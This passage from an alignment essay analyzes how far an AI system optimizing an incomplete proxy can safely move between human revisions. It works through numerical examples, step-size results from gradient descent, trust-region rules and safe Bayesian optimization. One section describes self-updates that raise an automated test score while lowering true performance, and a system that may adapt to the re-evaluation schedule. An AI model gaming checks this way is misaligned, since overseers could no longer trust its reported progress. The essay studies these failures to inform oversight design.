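Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 3 assumes the compactness condition from Theorem 2, which the linear case does not satisfy. In Neth's example, the state can move along the line $x + 2y = 4$ forever, giving up $x$ for $y$, without becoming infeasible or losing utility. The same happens whenever both functions are linear and there are at least two attributes. However, the proof of Theorem 3 never uses compactness, so its guarantee still applies in the linear case, and at any distance.

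Few real objectives are linear over a wide range. A designer could reasonably treat a small reallocation of screen space as linear, since each slot given to one kind of video is taken from another. The constraint may well stay linear for larger changes too, but the tenth news video in a feed is probably worth less to a user than the first. This curvature in $U$ limits the step in the same way as curvature in $C$ would.

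### Where no step is short enough

A shorter step helps only when there is a gap in sensitivity. With four attributes and at most two named, the guarantee ends at the stall described earlier, where revenue, quality and diversity are at 4, well-being is at about 7.21, and utility is 19.21 out of a possible 20. If the designer names any two of the three tied attributes, the third has the same value, so the exact formula gives a radius of zero.

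Suppose the designer specifies revenue and quality, and the system raises revenue by cutting diversity. A step of length 1 loses about 0.125 in utility, while a step of length 0.1 loses about 0.00125, a hundredth as much. Shorter steps reduce the loss, but no step length produces a gain from this trade.

The thesis defines efficiency a little differently, by comparing only how far the unmentioned attributes have moved. Under that definition, the system could not cut diversity to 3.43 to raise revenue alone to 4.5, because splitting the increase between revenue and quality would use fewer resources. The system would instead raise both to 4.25, and diversity would fall to about 3.45. The human would still lose utility, though 0.05 instead of 0.07, so the stall remains.

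Stalls can leave a shortfall much larger than 0.79. If revenue, quality and diversity are all at 1 and well-being is at about 9.85, the same three attributes tie and utility is only about 12.8. No step size would guarantee an improvement for a service that began in this state, even though almost any transfer out of well-being would help.

States close to a stall have a small safe radius for the same reason. With revenue and quality at 3.9, diversity at 4.2 and well-being at about 7.21, the safe radius is about 0.42. Diversity sets this limit, even though well-being has a large margin.

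Hadfield-Menell's thesis also describes the end point as the state where the top $J$ sensitivities are equal, where $J$ is the number of named attributes. This puts the end point too early, because the designer can still name both attributes in a tied pair as long as the next attribute is less sensitive.

A different kind of restriction gets past the stall. Suppose the system can hold every unmentioned attribute fixed, and the designer names the most and the least sensitive attributes in each round. Starting from the stall, the designer could name:

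1. revenue and well-being, which both settle at about 5.83, for a utility of 19.66;
2. quality and revenue, which both settle at 5, for a utility of 19.83;
3. diversity and well-being, which also settle at 5, for the full 20.

The designer can let the system run for any length of time in each round. With everything else fixed, the proxy equals true utility at every state the system can reach, so the system cannot overshoot.

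### What the current state leaves out

The human needs only the sensitivities at the present state to choose which attributes to name, but choosing the step size also requires the curvature of $U$ and $C$ in states the system has not reached. At a revision, the human has seen only the path so far.

Services that look identical at a revision can have very different safe radii. Suppose the state is again $(6, 8)$, with true utility $x + y$ and sensitivities of 1/12 and 1/16. If the boundary is the circle, the break-even step is 2.84. If it is instead the straight line $12x + 16y = 200$, which touches the circle at $(6, 8)$, utility keeps rising to 16.67, where $y$ reaches its floor. If the boundary bends ten times as sharply as the circle near $(6, 8)$, the break-even step is only about 0.28. The state, its utility and both sensitivities are the same in all three cases, so a designer who knew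 them exactly could not tell which service was running.

The thesis suggests that the local guarantee partly explains why optimization tends to work well in the short term, since people write objectives that suit circumstances close to their own. This seems plausible, but it doesn't show how close the circumstances must be. In these three services, the largest safe step ranges from 0.28 to as far as the floor allows.

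The record of past rounds does contain some evidence about curvature. Suppose the designer of the circular service reviews it when $x$ is 6, 6.5 and 7. Utility rises by 0.099 over the first interval and by 0.042 over the second. If the gains keep shrinking by the same amount, the next interval will bring a loss of about 0.015, so the designer should change the proxy or stop. That would be the right decision. (The actual loss would be 0.027, because the decline is accelerating.)

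This method has two weaknesses. The designer has to measure true utility to within about a hundredth of a unit, but used a proxy because true utility was hard to measure. The forecast also assumes that the boundary ahead bends roughly as it did behind. A designer with independent grounds for believing that, such as a known budget or a physical limit, could put an upper bound on the curvature and calculate a safe step from it. Without such grounds, steady gains so far don't rule out a sharp bend just past the current state.

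## What happens over many rounds when steps are too large

A gain in every round does not guarantee a good final state. In the two-attribute example, true utility is $x + y$ and the state starts at $(6, 8)$ on the circular boundary. If the system moves 0.25 along the boundary in the first round and half as far in each round after that, utility rises every time. But the state never gets more than 0.5 from where it began, so utility never exceeds 14.082, below the peak of 14.142. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 4 does not rule this out because it sets only a maximum step size.

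Utility can also fall in some rounds and still finish close to the optimum. Whether it does depends on how the steps are chosen, and with steps of a fixed length it can end far from the optimum.

### Fixed steps around the peak

Suppose the system always moves at full speed, so every round covers the same distance along the circle. At each revision, the designer names whichever attribute is more sensitive. True utility then changes as follows.

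| Round | Step of 0.5 | Step of 2.84 | Step of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14.000 | 14.000 | 14.000 |
| 1 | 14.082 | 14.000 | 13.674 |
| 2 | 14.130 | 14.000 | 14.000 |
| 3 | 14.142 | 14.000 | 13.674 |
| 4 | 14.130 | 14.000 | 14.000 |
| 5 | 14.142 | 14.000 | 13.674 |

With a step of 0.5, the third round moves the state about 0.08 past the peak. The designer then names $y$, the system moves it back 0.5, and the state alternates between those two points from then on. With a step of 2.84, the state alternates between $(6, 8)$ and $(8, 6)$, and the human gains nothing.

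With a step of 4, the state alternates between $(6, 8)$ and about $(8.64, 5.03)$. Utility never rises above its starting value, and on average it is lower than if the system had never run. Better choices of attribute cannot fix this, because the designer already names the best one in every round.

### When to switch off

The alternation at 0.5 does no harm but gains nothing, and the designer can end it by switching the system off once the step exceeds the safe radius. Let $a$ be the distance along the circle from the current state to the peak. Utility falls short of the peak by about $0.071a^2$. A step of length $2a$ carries the state equally far past the peak and leaves utility unchanged, so a step $h$ raises utility only if it is shorter than $2a$. If the designer stops as soon as $h$ exceeds $2a$, then $a$ is at most $h/2$ and the shortfall is at most about $0.018h^2$. Reaching that point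 from $(6, 8)$ takes about $1.42/h$ rounds.

| Step | Rounds before switching off | Limit on the shortfall | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.0044 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 0.00018 | 0.00003 |

A step one tenth as long reduces the limit on the shortfall to a hundredth of its size but takes roughly ten times as many rounds. The extra rounds may not be worth it. One round with a step of 1 brings 0.130 of the 0.142 available, and fourteen rounds with a step of 0.1 add only the last 0.012.

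This result depends on the safe radius reaching zero only at the optimum, which is true here because the designer names one of the two attributes. In the four-attribute service, the same rule would switch the system off at the stall, 0.79 short of the optimum, however small the steps were.

### The same limit in gradient descent

Gradient descent, the counterpart of gradient ascent for minimizing a function $f$, has a closely matching limit. Each round moves from $x$ to $x - \eta \nabla f(x)$, where $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is a positive multiplier. Suppose the gradient never changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved. $L$ is called the *smoothness constant*, and a large $L$ allows sharp bends. The *descent lemma* then guarantees that

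$$f\big(x - \eta \nabla f(x)\big) \ \le\ f(x) - \eta\Big(1 - \frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2.$$

As in the proof of Theorem 3, the gain is proportional to the distance moved, and the possible loss from curvature is proportional to the square of that distance. The gain exceeds the possible loss whenever $\eta$ is less than $2/L$. The guaranteed decrease is largest at $\eta = 1/L$, half the limit, as it was with $r_0$.

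We can check this against the example by letting $f$ be the shortfall from peak utility. At $(6, 8)$, the shortfall decreases by 0.2 per unit of distance along the circle, and the slope changes by at most about 0.141 per unit. The lemma therefore allows a move of up to $2 \times 0.2 / 0.141$, or about 2.83, which is close to the true break-even step of 2.84.

In gradient descent, the step size $\eta$ multiplies the slope, so the moves get shorter as the slope flattens, and a constant $\eta$ below $2/L$ can settle at the minimum. The revision loop does not shorten its moves automatically, and this difference matters over many rounds. A system rewarded for raising $x$ can move just as fast near the peak as far from it, so somebody has to shorten the step deliberately.

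Above the limit, the two processes fail in different ways. For the function $f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}Lx^2$, each round multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta L$. At $\eta = 2/L$, the state jumps between $x$ and $-x$, like the service with a step of 2.84. With a larger step, each jump is longer than the last. *Convexity of Optimization Curves* (2025) shows that for quadratic functions, the values never increase when the step is at most $2/L$ and may diverge when it is larger. Only the cap on its speed kept the service with a step of 4 from diverging.

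### Schedules with occasional long steps

A process can do well without the decrease in every round that the descent lemma guarantees. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that at reasonable step sizes, the training loss of a neural network does not fall in every round. According to *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024), the loss still falls over longer stretches. But that paper proves, for the losses it studies, that above some constant step size, gradient descent fails to converge to a minimum from almost every starting point.

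Schedules that vary the step size pose the stronger challenge to small steps. In *Provably Faster Gradient Descent via Long Steps*, Grimmer (2023) studied fixed patterns of steps on convex functions, with steps measured in units of $1/L$. One pattern alternates between 2.9 and 1.5. A step of 2.9 can increase $f$ by more than the next step is certain to recover, so a proof that checks one round at a time cannot show that the pattern works. Grimmer instead used computer-generated proofs that cover the whole pattern at once. After $T$ rounds, the error of the alternating pattern is at most about $LD^2/(2.2T)$, where $D$ bounds the distance to the minimum. A pattern of 127 steps, one of them 370 units long, lowers this bound to about $LD^2/(5.8T)$.

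The textbook bound for a constant step of 1 is $LD^2/(2T+2)$, so this looks like nearly a threefold improvement. But Grimmer notes that a sharper analysis of the constant step gives a denominator of $4T + 2$, and that steps between 1 and 2 can double the denominator again, so the constants alone don't show that long steps are better than the best short ones. In tests on random least-squares problems, the speed-ups were proportional to the average step, and the error oscillated within each pattern.

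Later work made the case much stronger. Altschuler and Parrilo (2023), in *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging I*, explain the advantage as a hedge: functions on which short steps do badly are ones on which long steps do well, and the reverse. An example from their later overview, *Stepsize Hedging* (Altschuler and Parrilo, 2026), is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the curvature of $f$ lies between 1 and 4. The best constant $\eta$ is 2/5, which multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.6 per round, or 0.36 over two rounds, in the worst case. Now alternate between 1/3 and 1/2:

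- Where the curvature is 1, the two steps multiply the distance by 2/3 and 1/2, which makes 1/3 over the pair.
- Where the curvature is 4, they multiply it by $-1/3$ and $-1$, which again leaves 1/3 of the distance.

The step of 1/2 makes no progress at all on the steep function, but the pair still does better than two equal steps.

Altschuler and Parrilo extended this idea into the *silver schedule*, which joins two copies of a shorter schedule with a longer step between them. Its first seven steps, in units of $1/L$, are 1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2 and 1.41. On the function $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, starting from $x = 1$, the first three steps reduce the distance to the minimum to 0.17. The fourth raises it to 0.41, which makes $f$ almost six times larger, and the last three reduce it to 0.07. A constant step of 1 would solve this problem in one round. The long steps help on nearly flat functions,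 where the distance covered depends on the sum of the steps, which is 13.1 here compared with 7 for seven steps of 1.

Over $n$ rounds, the worst-case error under the silver schedule shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1.27}$, compared with $n^{-1}$ in the textbook result for constant steps. Reducing the error bound a thousandfold therefore takes about 230 times as many rounds, rather than 1,000 times. Jeong and Hong (2026) prove in *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent* that no schedule fixed in advance can improve on the silver schedule's rate by more than a constant factor, even if some of its steps go backwards.

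Small steps are not always best over many rounds. For smooth convex functions, requiring a gain in every round makes the process slower than allowing losses in some rounds.

### What long steps need

This result does not apply directly to the revision of AI objectives, because the schedules require several things that the revision loop does not provide.

The silver schedule requires a known stopping time, because its guarantee holds only after 1, 3, 7, 15 rounds and so on. Kornowski and Shamir (2024), in *Open Problem*, pointed out that the errors in between can remain surprisingly large forever. For example, with $f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, $f$ falls to about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ of its starting value after 1,023 rounds. The long step at round 1,024 raises it back to 17 per cent of its starting value, the same level as after rounds 2, 4 and 8. A human may send OFF at any revision, so the error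 needs to be small at every revision.

Even then, *Anytime Acceleration of Gradient Descent* (2024) gives a schedule that is faster than constant steps at every stopping time. Ye and Liu (2026) prove in *Improved Gradient Descent Lower Bounds Beyond Nesterov* that no such schedule can match the silver rate. Their later paper, *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* (2026), puts the best possible exponent for such schedules at about 1.12, compared with 1.27 for the silver rate.

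The schedules also need the full gradient, because the shorter steps that repair the damage from a long step each follow a gradient that includes every variable. In the revision loop, if a long step has reduced five attributes and the designer can name only two, the system may restore those two by further reducing the other three.

*Empirical and computer-aided robustness analysis of long-step and accelerated methods* (Vernimmen and Glineur, 2025) computes the worst case over 50 rounds when the gradient can be wrong by up to a fraction $\delta$ of its own length. For $\delta$ of 0.4 or more, most of the methods studied, including short-step ones, can end up worse than where they started. The limit on a constant step also falls from $2/L$ to $2/\big((1+\delta)L\big)$. Dividing every step by $1 + \delta$ improves the worst case considerably, but the long-step schedule remains less robust than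 a shortened constant step.

For comparison, a proxy that includes two of four equally valuable attributes drops half of the gradient's components, an error of about 0.71. The analogy is loose, because the revision model has a resource constraint and the gradient methods here have none. Vernimmen and Glineur also found that rounding the gradient heavily did no significant harm on a real classification task, so the worst case may be rare. But Theorem 3 gives a worst-case guarantee, so a designer who wants to keep it should take the worst case seriously. *Worst-case convergence analysis of relatively inexact gradient descent on smooth convex functions* (2025) sensibly concludes that it is safer to err towards smaller steps when the gradient is inexact.

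Finally, a long step is worth the risk only if later steps can undo it. In gradient descent, variables can always return to an earlier value, but some changes an AI system makes in the world are irreversible. The intermediate values in gradient descent also affect no one, and an optimizer's worst-case rate measures only the final error. Users of a recommendation service, however, would experience every bad round.

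### Keeping the step within bounds

Long steps can still be useful in the revision loop when the state is far from the optimum, because the safe radius is larger there. Starting from $(6, 8)$, steps of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, all inside the safe radius, bring the state within 0.02 of the peak in three rounds. A fixed step of 0.1 would take fourteen rounds to reach the same place.

The designer can shorten the step by slowing the system or by shortening the interval between reviews. The guarantee is the same either way, but the practical effects differ. Suppose the target step is 0.1. A system that moves 1 per week needs a review about every 17 hours and gets close to the peak in ten days. A system that moves 0.1 per week needs only one review a week but takes fourteen weeks. Both need the same number of reviews, so slowing the system doesn't reduce the total work. It gives reviewers more time for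 each decision but makes users wait longer for the benefit.

The designer can also use a proxy that rewards the system for bringing $x$ to a *target value* instead of for raising it without limit. Such a proxy falls outside Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the proxy always rises with every named attribute. With a target of 6.5, an efficient system goes from $(6, 8)$ to about $(6.5, 7.60)$ and stops. Utility is then 14.10 whether the designer comes back after one week or ten. The total change is limited by the target instead of by speed and interval, which makes a target attractive when the designer cannot be sure of returning on time.

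The designer still has to choose the target, which requires the same knowledge as choosing a step. A target of 8 leaves the human no better off, and a target of 9 lowers utility to 13.36. A target also doesn't prevent waste, since an inefficient system could bring $x$ to 6.5 and leave $y$ at 5. If the system is uncertain whether $x$ has reached the target, it may keep using resources to make sure.

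A designer who doesn't know the safe radius can estimate it from results. *Trust-region methods*, a family of algorithms in numerical optimization, do this by comparing two numbers after each round:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{actual gain}}{\text{predicted gain}}.$$

The prediction comes from a simple model of the function near the current state, and the algorithm relies on that model only within a certain distance, the trust region. A common version of the rule halves the distance if the ratio is below 1/4, doubles it if the ratio is above 3/4, and otherwise leaves it alone. (Related methods for training AI systems limit the change in a policy instead of a change in the state.)

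In the two-attribute example, the simplest prediction assumes that the slope at the start of the round stays constant, so a step of 2 from $(6, 8)$ should gain 0.4. It actually gains 0.118, so the ratio of actual to predicted gain is about 0.30. For a smooth peak like this one, that ratio is close to 1 minus the step divided by the break-even step. The designer can therefore use this ratio to calculate the correct break-even step, about 2.84, without knowing the curvature beforehand.

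The rule can also correct a process that starts with steps far too long. With a fixed step of 4, the service's utility alternated between 14 and 13.67 forever. Under the rule, the step shrinks from 4 to 2, 1 and then 0.5, and utility goes through 13.67, 14.12, 14.00, 14.13, 14.12 and 14.14. After six rounds, utility is within 0.001 of the peak, although it fell in three of them.

Those losses are the main drawback. A trust-region algorithm normally tests a new point, calculates the ratio, and stays where it was if the result is poor. But the designer of a live service finds out that a step was too long only after taking it, so it makes sense to begin with a step that is probably too short and let the rule lengthen it.

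### When the measured gain is only a test score

The ratio is useful only if the "actual gain" is a gain in true utility, but in practice people often measure progress with an automated test. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong when such a test decides which of an AI system's proposed changes to itself to accept. Its main theorems show that, in full generality, no automated check can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. A separate result about repeated updates is more relevant here because it doesn't depend on the system trying to outwit the test.

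Suppose a system is given 100 tasks. Its test score is the number it solves within a time limit, and its true score is the number it solves at all. The first version solves all 100 but too slowly, so its test score is 0 and its true score is 100. Each update makes the system fast enough on one task and makes it give a wrong answer on another that was still slow. The test score rises by 1 each round, because the slow task already counted as a failure. The true score falls by 1. After 50 rounds, both scores are 50.

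Each update already changes only two tasks out of 100, so smaller steps would not have helped. A trust-region rule that used the test score would make matters worse. If it predicted a gain of 1 in each round, the actual gain would match the prediction every time, and the rule would keep doubling the step.

Like the system in Proposition 3, the updates fail because they are wasteful. The system could have become fast on one task without breaking another, with the same test score. An efficient system, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense, would therefore never have made these changes. But a check based only on the test score cannot enforce efficiency, because the waste is entirely in what the test does not measure.

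Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the quick test for individual rounds and periodically re-evaluating with a larger time budget, which would reveal the lost tasks. If the designer did this every ten rounds, the first re-evaluation would show a true score of 90 instead of 100. It is still unknown how fast the losses can grow when the system adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

Under the step-size condition, an automated check counts as a revision only if it measures what people actually value. In this example, re-evaluations are ten rounds apart, so the step is everything the system changes in those ten rounds.

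## Utility that drops steeply or suddenly

A review that measures true utility perfectly can still come too late if utility falls sharply between reviews. How much a short step helps depends on whether utility drops along a steep but smooth slope, changes direction abruptly at a kink, or jumps to a lower value.

### A steep slope

Take the two-attribute example again, starting from $(6, 8)$ with $x$ as the named attribute, and suppose that users begin to leave when $y$ falls below 7.5, so that below this level

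$$U = x + y - 50{,}000\,(7.5 - y)^3.$$

When $y$ reaches 7.4, the extra loss is 50. The function is still concave and twice continuously differentiable, so Theorem 3 still applies and a safe radius still exists, but it is smaller. Utility returns to its starting value of 14 after a distance of 0.81 along the boundary, instead of 2.84.

The formula for $r_0$ works poorly when utility drops steeply. Over a region that extends down to $y = 7.4$, the curvature bound $A_2$ is 15,000 and $r_0$ is about 0.00002. A designer who knew where the slope began could end the region there and get a guarantee that holds almost up to the slope, so knowing the location of a steep slope is more useful than knowing its curvature.

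When the slope is smooth, the designer also gets some warning. With steps of 0.1, the state moves just past 7.5 in the eighth round, and utility still rises slightly. At that review, $y$ is more than four times as sensitive as $x$, so the designer names $y$ and the system turns back. With a step of 1, there is no review in between, and utility falls to about $-120$. The drop is this large because a concave function that has started to fall steeply in some direction keeps falling at least as steeply.

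### A kink

Suppose instead that true utility is $\min(x, y)$, so the human is only as well off as the scarcer attribute allows. This function is concave but has a kink wherever $x = y$. There, raising $x$ alone adds nothing, while lowering it by one unit costs one unit. The marginal utility of $x$ is therefore 0 in one direction and 1 in the other, and sensitivity is undefined. The premise that fails is differentiability. (This function also breaks the model's rule that utility rises with every attribute, but a kink need not.)

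Utility changes much as before except at the kink, where the peak is now sharp. From $(6, 8)$, utility equals $x$ until both attributes reach 7.07. If the system continues to raise $x$, utility returns to 6 after a total distance of 2.84, as before. A designer who switches the system off once the step is too long to raise utility stops within half a step of the peak. The shortfall was at most about $0.018h^2$ on the smooth peak, but here it can reach about $0.35h$. For a step of 0.1, the shortfall can be 0.035 instead of 0.00018.

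A kink can also prevent any gain in a single round. Let utility be $\min(x, y) + z$, with $x$ and $y$ at 3, $z$ at about 9.06, and squares that again add up to 100. If the designer can name only one attribute per round, naming $x$ raises it to 3.1 but lowers utility by 0.034, because $\min(x, y)$ stays at 3 while $z$ falls. A shorter step would reduce the loss but still produce no gain. If the designer then names $y$ and the system raises it to 3.1 as well, utility ends up 0.032 above where it started, an improvement that a designer who required a gain in every round would miss.

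### A limit on the loss

A weaker guarantee covers both slopes and kinks. The *Lipschitz constant* $K$ of true utility is the smallest number for which

$$|U(s) - U(s')| \ \le\ K\,\|s - s'\|$$

for every pair of states $s$ and $s'$ in the region of interest. In other words, $K$ is the steepest rate at which utility can change with distance. (It is not the smoothness constant $L$, which limits changes in the slope.) Since the state moves at most $h$ between revisions,

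$$U(s) \ \ge\ U(s^0) - Kh.$$

A step of size $h$ can reduce utility by at most $Kh$. This bound holds even if the system is wasteful and the human has named the wrong attributes, so it covers cases that Theorem 3 does not, but it does not guarantee any gain in utility.

When utility is a plain sum of four attributes, as in the recommendation service, $K$ is 2. The wasteful version of that service moved at most 0.1 per week, so a designer who switched it off at the first weekly decline would lose at most 0.2 in utility. If the designer never switches it off, shorter steps do not improve the bound, because ten steps of 0.1 can lower utility as much as one step of 1.

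For $\min(x, y)$, $K$ is 1, so the kink causes no problem here. The steep slope has a finite $K$ on any limited region, but on the region down to $y = 7.4$, $K$ is about 1,500. Keeping the possible loss below 0.1 would then require steps shorter than 0.00007, which is too short to be practical.

No finite $K$ works when utility jumps. Suppose utility is 50 lower whenever $y$ is below 7.5. Two states that differ by 0.001 in $y$, one on each side of the line, differ by about 50 in utility, so $K$ must be at least about 50,000. If they differ by 0.000001, $K$ must be at least about 50 million. The required $K$ grows without limit as the two states get closer, so no step is short enough to limit the loss.

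### Over the cliff

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out such a cliff by requiring $U$ to be continuous throughout their model. Concavity would also exclude a jump, because a concave function is at least as high midway between two points as the average of its values at those points. With $x$ fixed, utility at $y = 7.4$ is about 50 lower than at 7.5, while the average of the values at 7.3 and 7.5 is only about 25 lower, so this utility function is not concave.

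At $(6, 8)$, the cliff does not change utility or either sensitivity. The smooth calculation still allows the system to travel 2.84 along the boundary, but the cliff is 0.79 away. A step of 1 lowers utility from 14 to about $-35.9$.

Steps of 0.1 lead to the same result. Utility rises from 14 to 14.106 over seven rounds, then drops to about $-35.9$ in the eighth. Steps of 0.01 would delay the drop to the eightieth round but would not make it smaller.

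None of the methods for judging a step from past results would have helped. The gains shrink smoothly from 0.019 in the first round to 0.011 in the seventh, so a designer who extrapolates them expects a gain of about 0.009 in the eighth. The trust-region rule does worse. If it starts with a step of 0.1, it doubles the step in each of the first three rounds because the actual gain is close enough to the predicted one, and the system reaches the drop in the fourth round instead of the eighth.

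Small steps shorten the time spent at low utility after the drop, if the drop causes no permanent damage. If the state moves at a speed of 1 per week and the designer names $y$ as soon as the loss appears, utility is low for under three hours with steps of 0.1, and for about three days with a step of 1. But small steps prevent the drop only if there is some warning before it, or if the human stops in time for some other reason.

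Stopping early gives up little utility in this example. After seven rounds, utility is within 0.04 of the smooth peak, and the eighth round would add at most another 0.009. If the loss would last as long as the gain, a chance of about 1 in 5,000 that a cliff of this size lies within the next step makes stopping the better choice.

### Certifying the next step

The remaining option is to monitor a quantity that changes smoothly as the drop approaches. *Safe Bayesian optimization* is a family of methods that uses this idea. Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting of a system, such as the gains of a robot's controller, using a few noisy trials. The safe version must also keep a measured quantity above a limit in every trial.

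The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed for uses such as choosing therapies without hurting the patient. It begins with at least one setting that people already know to be safe. Let $f(z)$ be the measured quantity at setting $z$, let $q$ be the limit, and let $\ell(z)$ be a cautious lower estimate of $f(z)$ from the trials so far. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$, then every setting $z'$ is safe whose distance from $z$ is at most

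$$\frac{\ell(z) - q}{K},$$

which is the safety margin divided by the steepest possible slope. The learner tries only settings that it has certified in this way. Among those that might be the best, or might allow it to certify new ones, it tries the one it is least certain about. Each trial can raise $\ell$ and so enlarge the safe set.

The same rule would keep the two-attribute service above $y = 7.5$, where utility drops suddenly. Because $y$ cannot fall by more than the distance the state moves, $K$ is 1. At $(6, 8)$ the margin is 0.5, which allows a step of 0.5. The following steps are about 0.19, 0.07 and 0.02, and the state gets closer to the threshold without crossing it. However, the designer has to know that the threshold is 7.5, and the record of utility did not show this.

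Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, every trial is safe and the learner eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can reach, which may not be the best overall. Suppose the settings lie along a line and are safe above 7.5 and below 6.5, but not in between. Everything within the certified distance of a tested setting is safe, so the certified stretch must end before the gap, however many trials the learner runs. With more dimensions, there may be a way around the gap.

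In the problem SafeOpt addresses, one trial does not affect which settings are available in the next, so the learner could try a setting on the far side of the gap without trying those in between. It doesn't, because it has no evidence that the setting is safe. In the revision loop, the state moves continuously, so the system would have to pass through the bad stretch to reach the far side.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on existing data, including about 1,700 films rated by 943 people, and set the safety limit at the average rating. For one user, the film known to be safe was *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the limit, while the fourth recommendation from a standard method with no safety rule, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it. Across the tests, SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations, but very rarely.

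### When the assumed smoothness is wrong

SafeOpt's lower estimate comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the function at untested settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty needed for the safety guarantee depends on a bound $B$ on the function's *norm*, which is larger for functions that vary more. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found no practical way to derive this bound from what engineers usually know. As far as they could tell, every existing implementation had replaced the proper calculation with a rule of thumb, so the guarantee no longer holds.

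They measured the consequences on 100 artificial functions whose norm was 10, with 10,000 runs on each. A run was unsafe if at least one trial fell below the limit.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, rule of thumb | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
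| SafeOpt, $B = 20$ (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |

Assuming too much smoothness led to unsafe trials, and assuming too little left most runs unable to explore. Averages across functions understate the first problem. With $B = 2.5$, fewer than 1% of runs were unsafe overall, but more than one in eight were unsafe on one function, and a user would not know in advance which kind of function they had.

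Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative, LoSBO, which ignores the statistical model and judges safety using only $K$ and a limit on the measurement noise. If both are correct, every trial is certain to be safe, not just highly likely to be. But LoSBO's perfect score in the table depends on a $K$ that the experimenters calculated from the true function, with 10% added. The result confirms that the method works when $K$ is right, but doesn't show how badly it fails otherwise.

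In the two-attribute service, for example, $y$ falls by between 0.6 and 0.66 per unit of distance before the cliff. A designer who assumed a $K$ of 0.5 would allow a first step of 1, which would go past the cliff.

Learning $K$ from trials does not solve the problem when every trial must already be safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest taking it from physical knowledge or accurate simulations instead. This is reasonable for a motor, but neither source exists for the rate at which people's lives get worse as a recommendation service changes.

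Later work has loosened the assumption without removing it. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows many more kinds of measurement error but still assumes the norm is known. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm from data, with statistical guarantees on the estimate.

*Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) deals with settings made of on/off switches, where the shortest move is to flip one switch. If the estimate of $K$ is too high, the method cannot certify any untried setting as safe. It therefore caps the estimate so that the neighbours of at least one tested setting always count as safe. This keeps the search going, but the function is still just as steep, so a neighbour counted as safe may be unsafe.

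Only one of these successors deals with jumps directly. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) generate many random functions that fit the trials so far, and treat a setting as safe only if all of these functions stay above the limit there. The method allows for jumps if some of the random functions contain them. It tuned a real pendulum on a rotating arm in 20 trials, all of them safe. This is better than its guarantee, which, as configured, allowed a 10% chance of failure in each trial.

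The pendulum test, however, used smooth random functions. The paper's only test of jumps used an artificial function, and it checked whether the bounds contained that function, not whether a learner could explore it safely. The paper leaves the effect of a wrong model to future work. Even with a better model, the method would have to reject every setting it had not already tried if a drop of 50 could plausibly occur anywhere.

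### Jumps and slopes in human values

Whether this matters for AI objectives depends partly on whether human values contain real jumps. Experiments offer little evidence on this. Schulz, Huys and colleagues (2016), in *Better safe than sorry*, asked people to find the highest point of an unknown function while avoiding outputs below a certain level, as one would avoid poison "at all cost". But the experimenters chose that level, so the task cannot show whether people's own values contain such a threshold.

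Many apparent jumps in utility become slopes when summed over many people. Suppose the loss of 50 occurs because users abandon the service, each at their own breaking point. If these breaking points are normally distributed around 7.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, utility falls smoothly as $y$ declines. With steps of 0.1, the designer sees the first drop, of about 0.02, at the third review, when fewer than one user in a thousand has left. This drop is a usable warning, although the loss was still sudden for each user who left.

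Averaging across people doesn't smooth the drop in utility when it happens at the same point for everyone. A regulator may close the service on the day it violates a legal minimum, or users may leave because other users are leaving. In such cases the sudden change is in the world and not in anyone's values, but true utility as a function of the state still drops sharply.

The width of a drop matters more for choosing a step size than whether the drop is a jump or a slope. A step of 1 lost more utility on the steep slope at 7.5 than on the cliff, even though the slope satisfied every assumption of Theorem 3. A designer should treat any drop narrower than one step as a jump. True jumps are probably rare in utility summed over large populations, but drops narrower than a month of an AI system's activity seem much more likely.

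Moral prohibitions are the clearest case of a real jump. Someone who thinks it wrong to deceive even one user sees a difference in kind between no deceptions and one. This is awkward to express in a utility function, because the designer would have to choose how many points to subtract for a deception, and the system would then deceive a user if the gain elsewhere were large enough. A limit like SafeOpt's $q$ avoids that choice, but it requires a measurement that gets worse before the first deception happens, and it is not obvious what that would be.

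## Steps that cross a threshold

When the two-attribute service went over a cliff at $y = 7.5$, utility fell by 50, but the designer could name $y$ and return the system to the safe side within hours. Crossing a *threshold*, by contrast, changes which states the system can reach afterwards, so stepping back does not undo the damage. Utility may hardly change at the moment of crossing.

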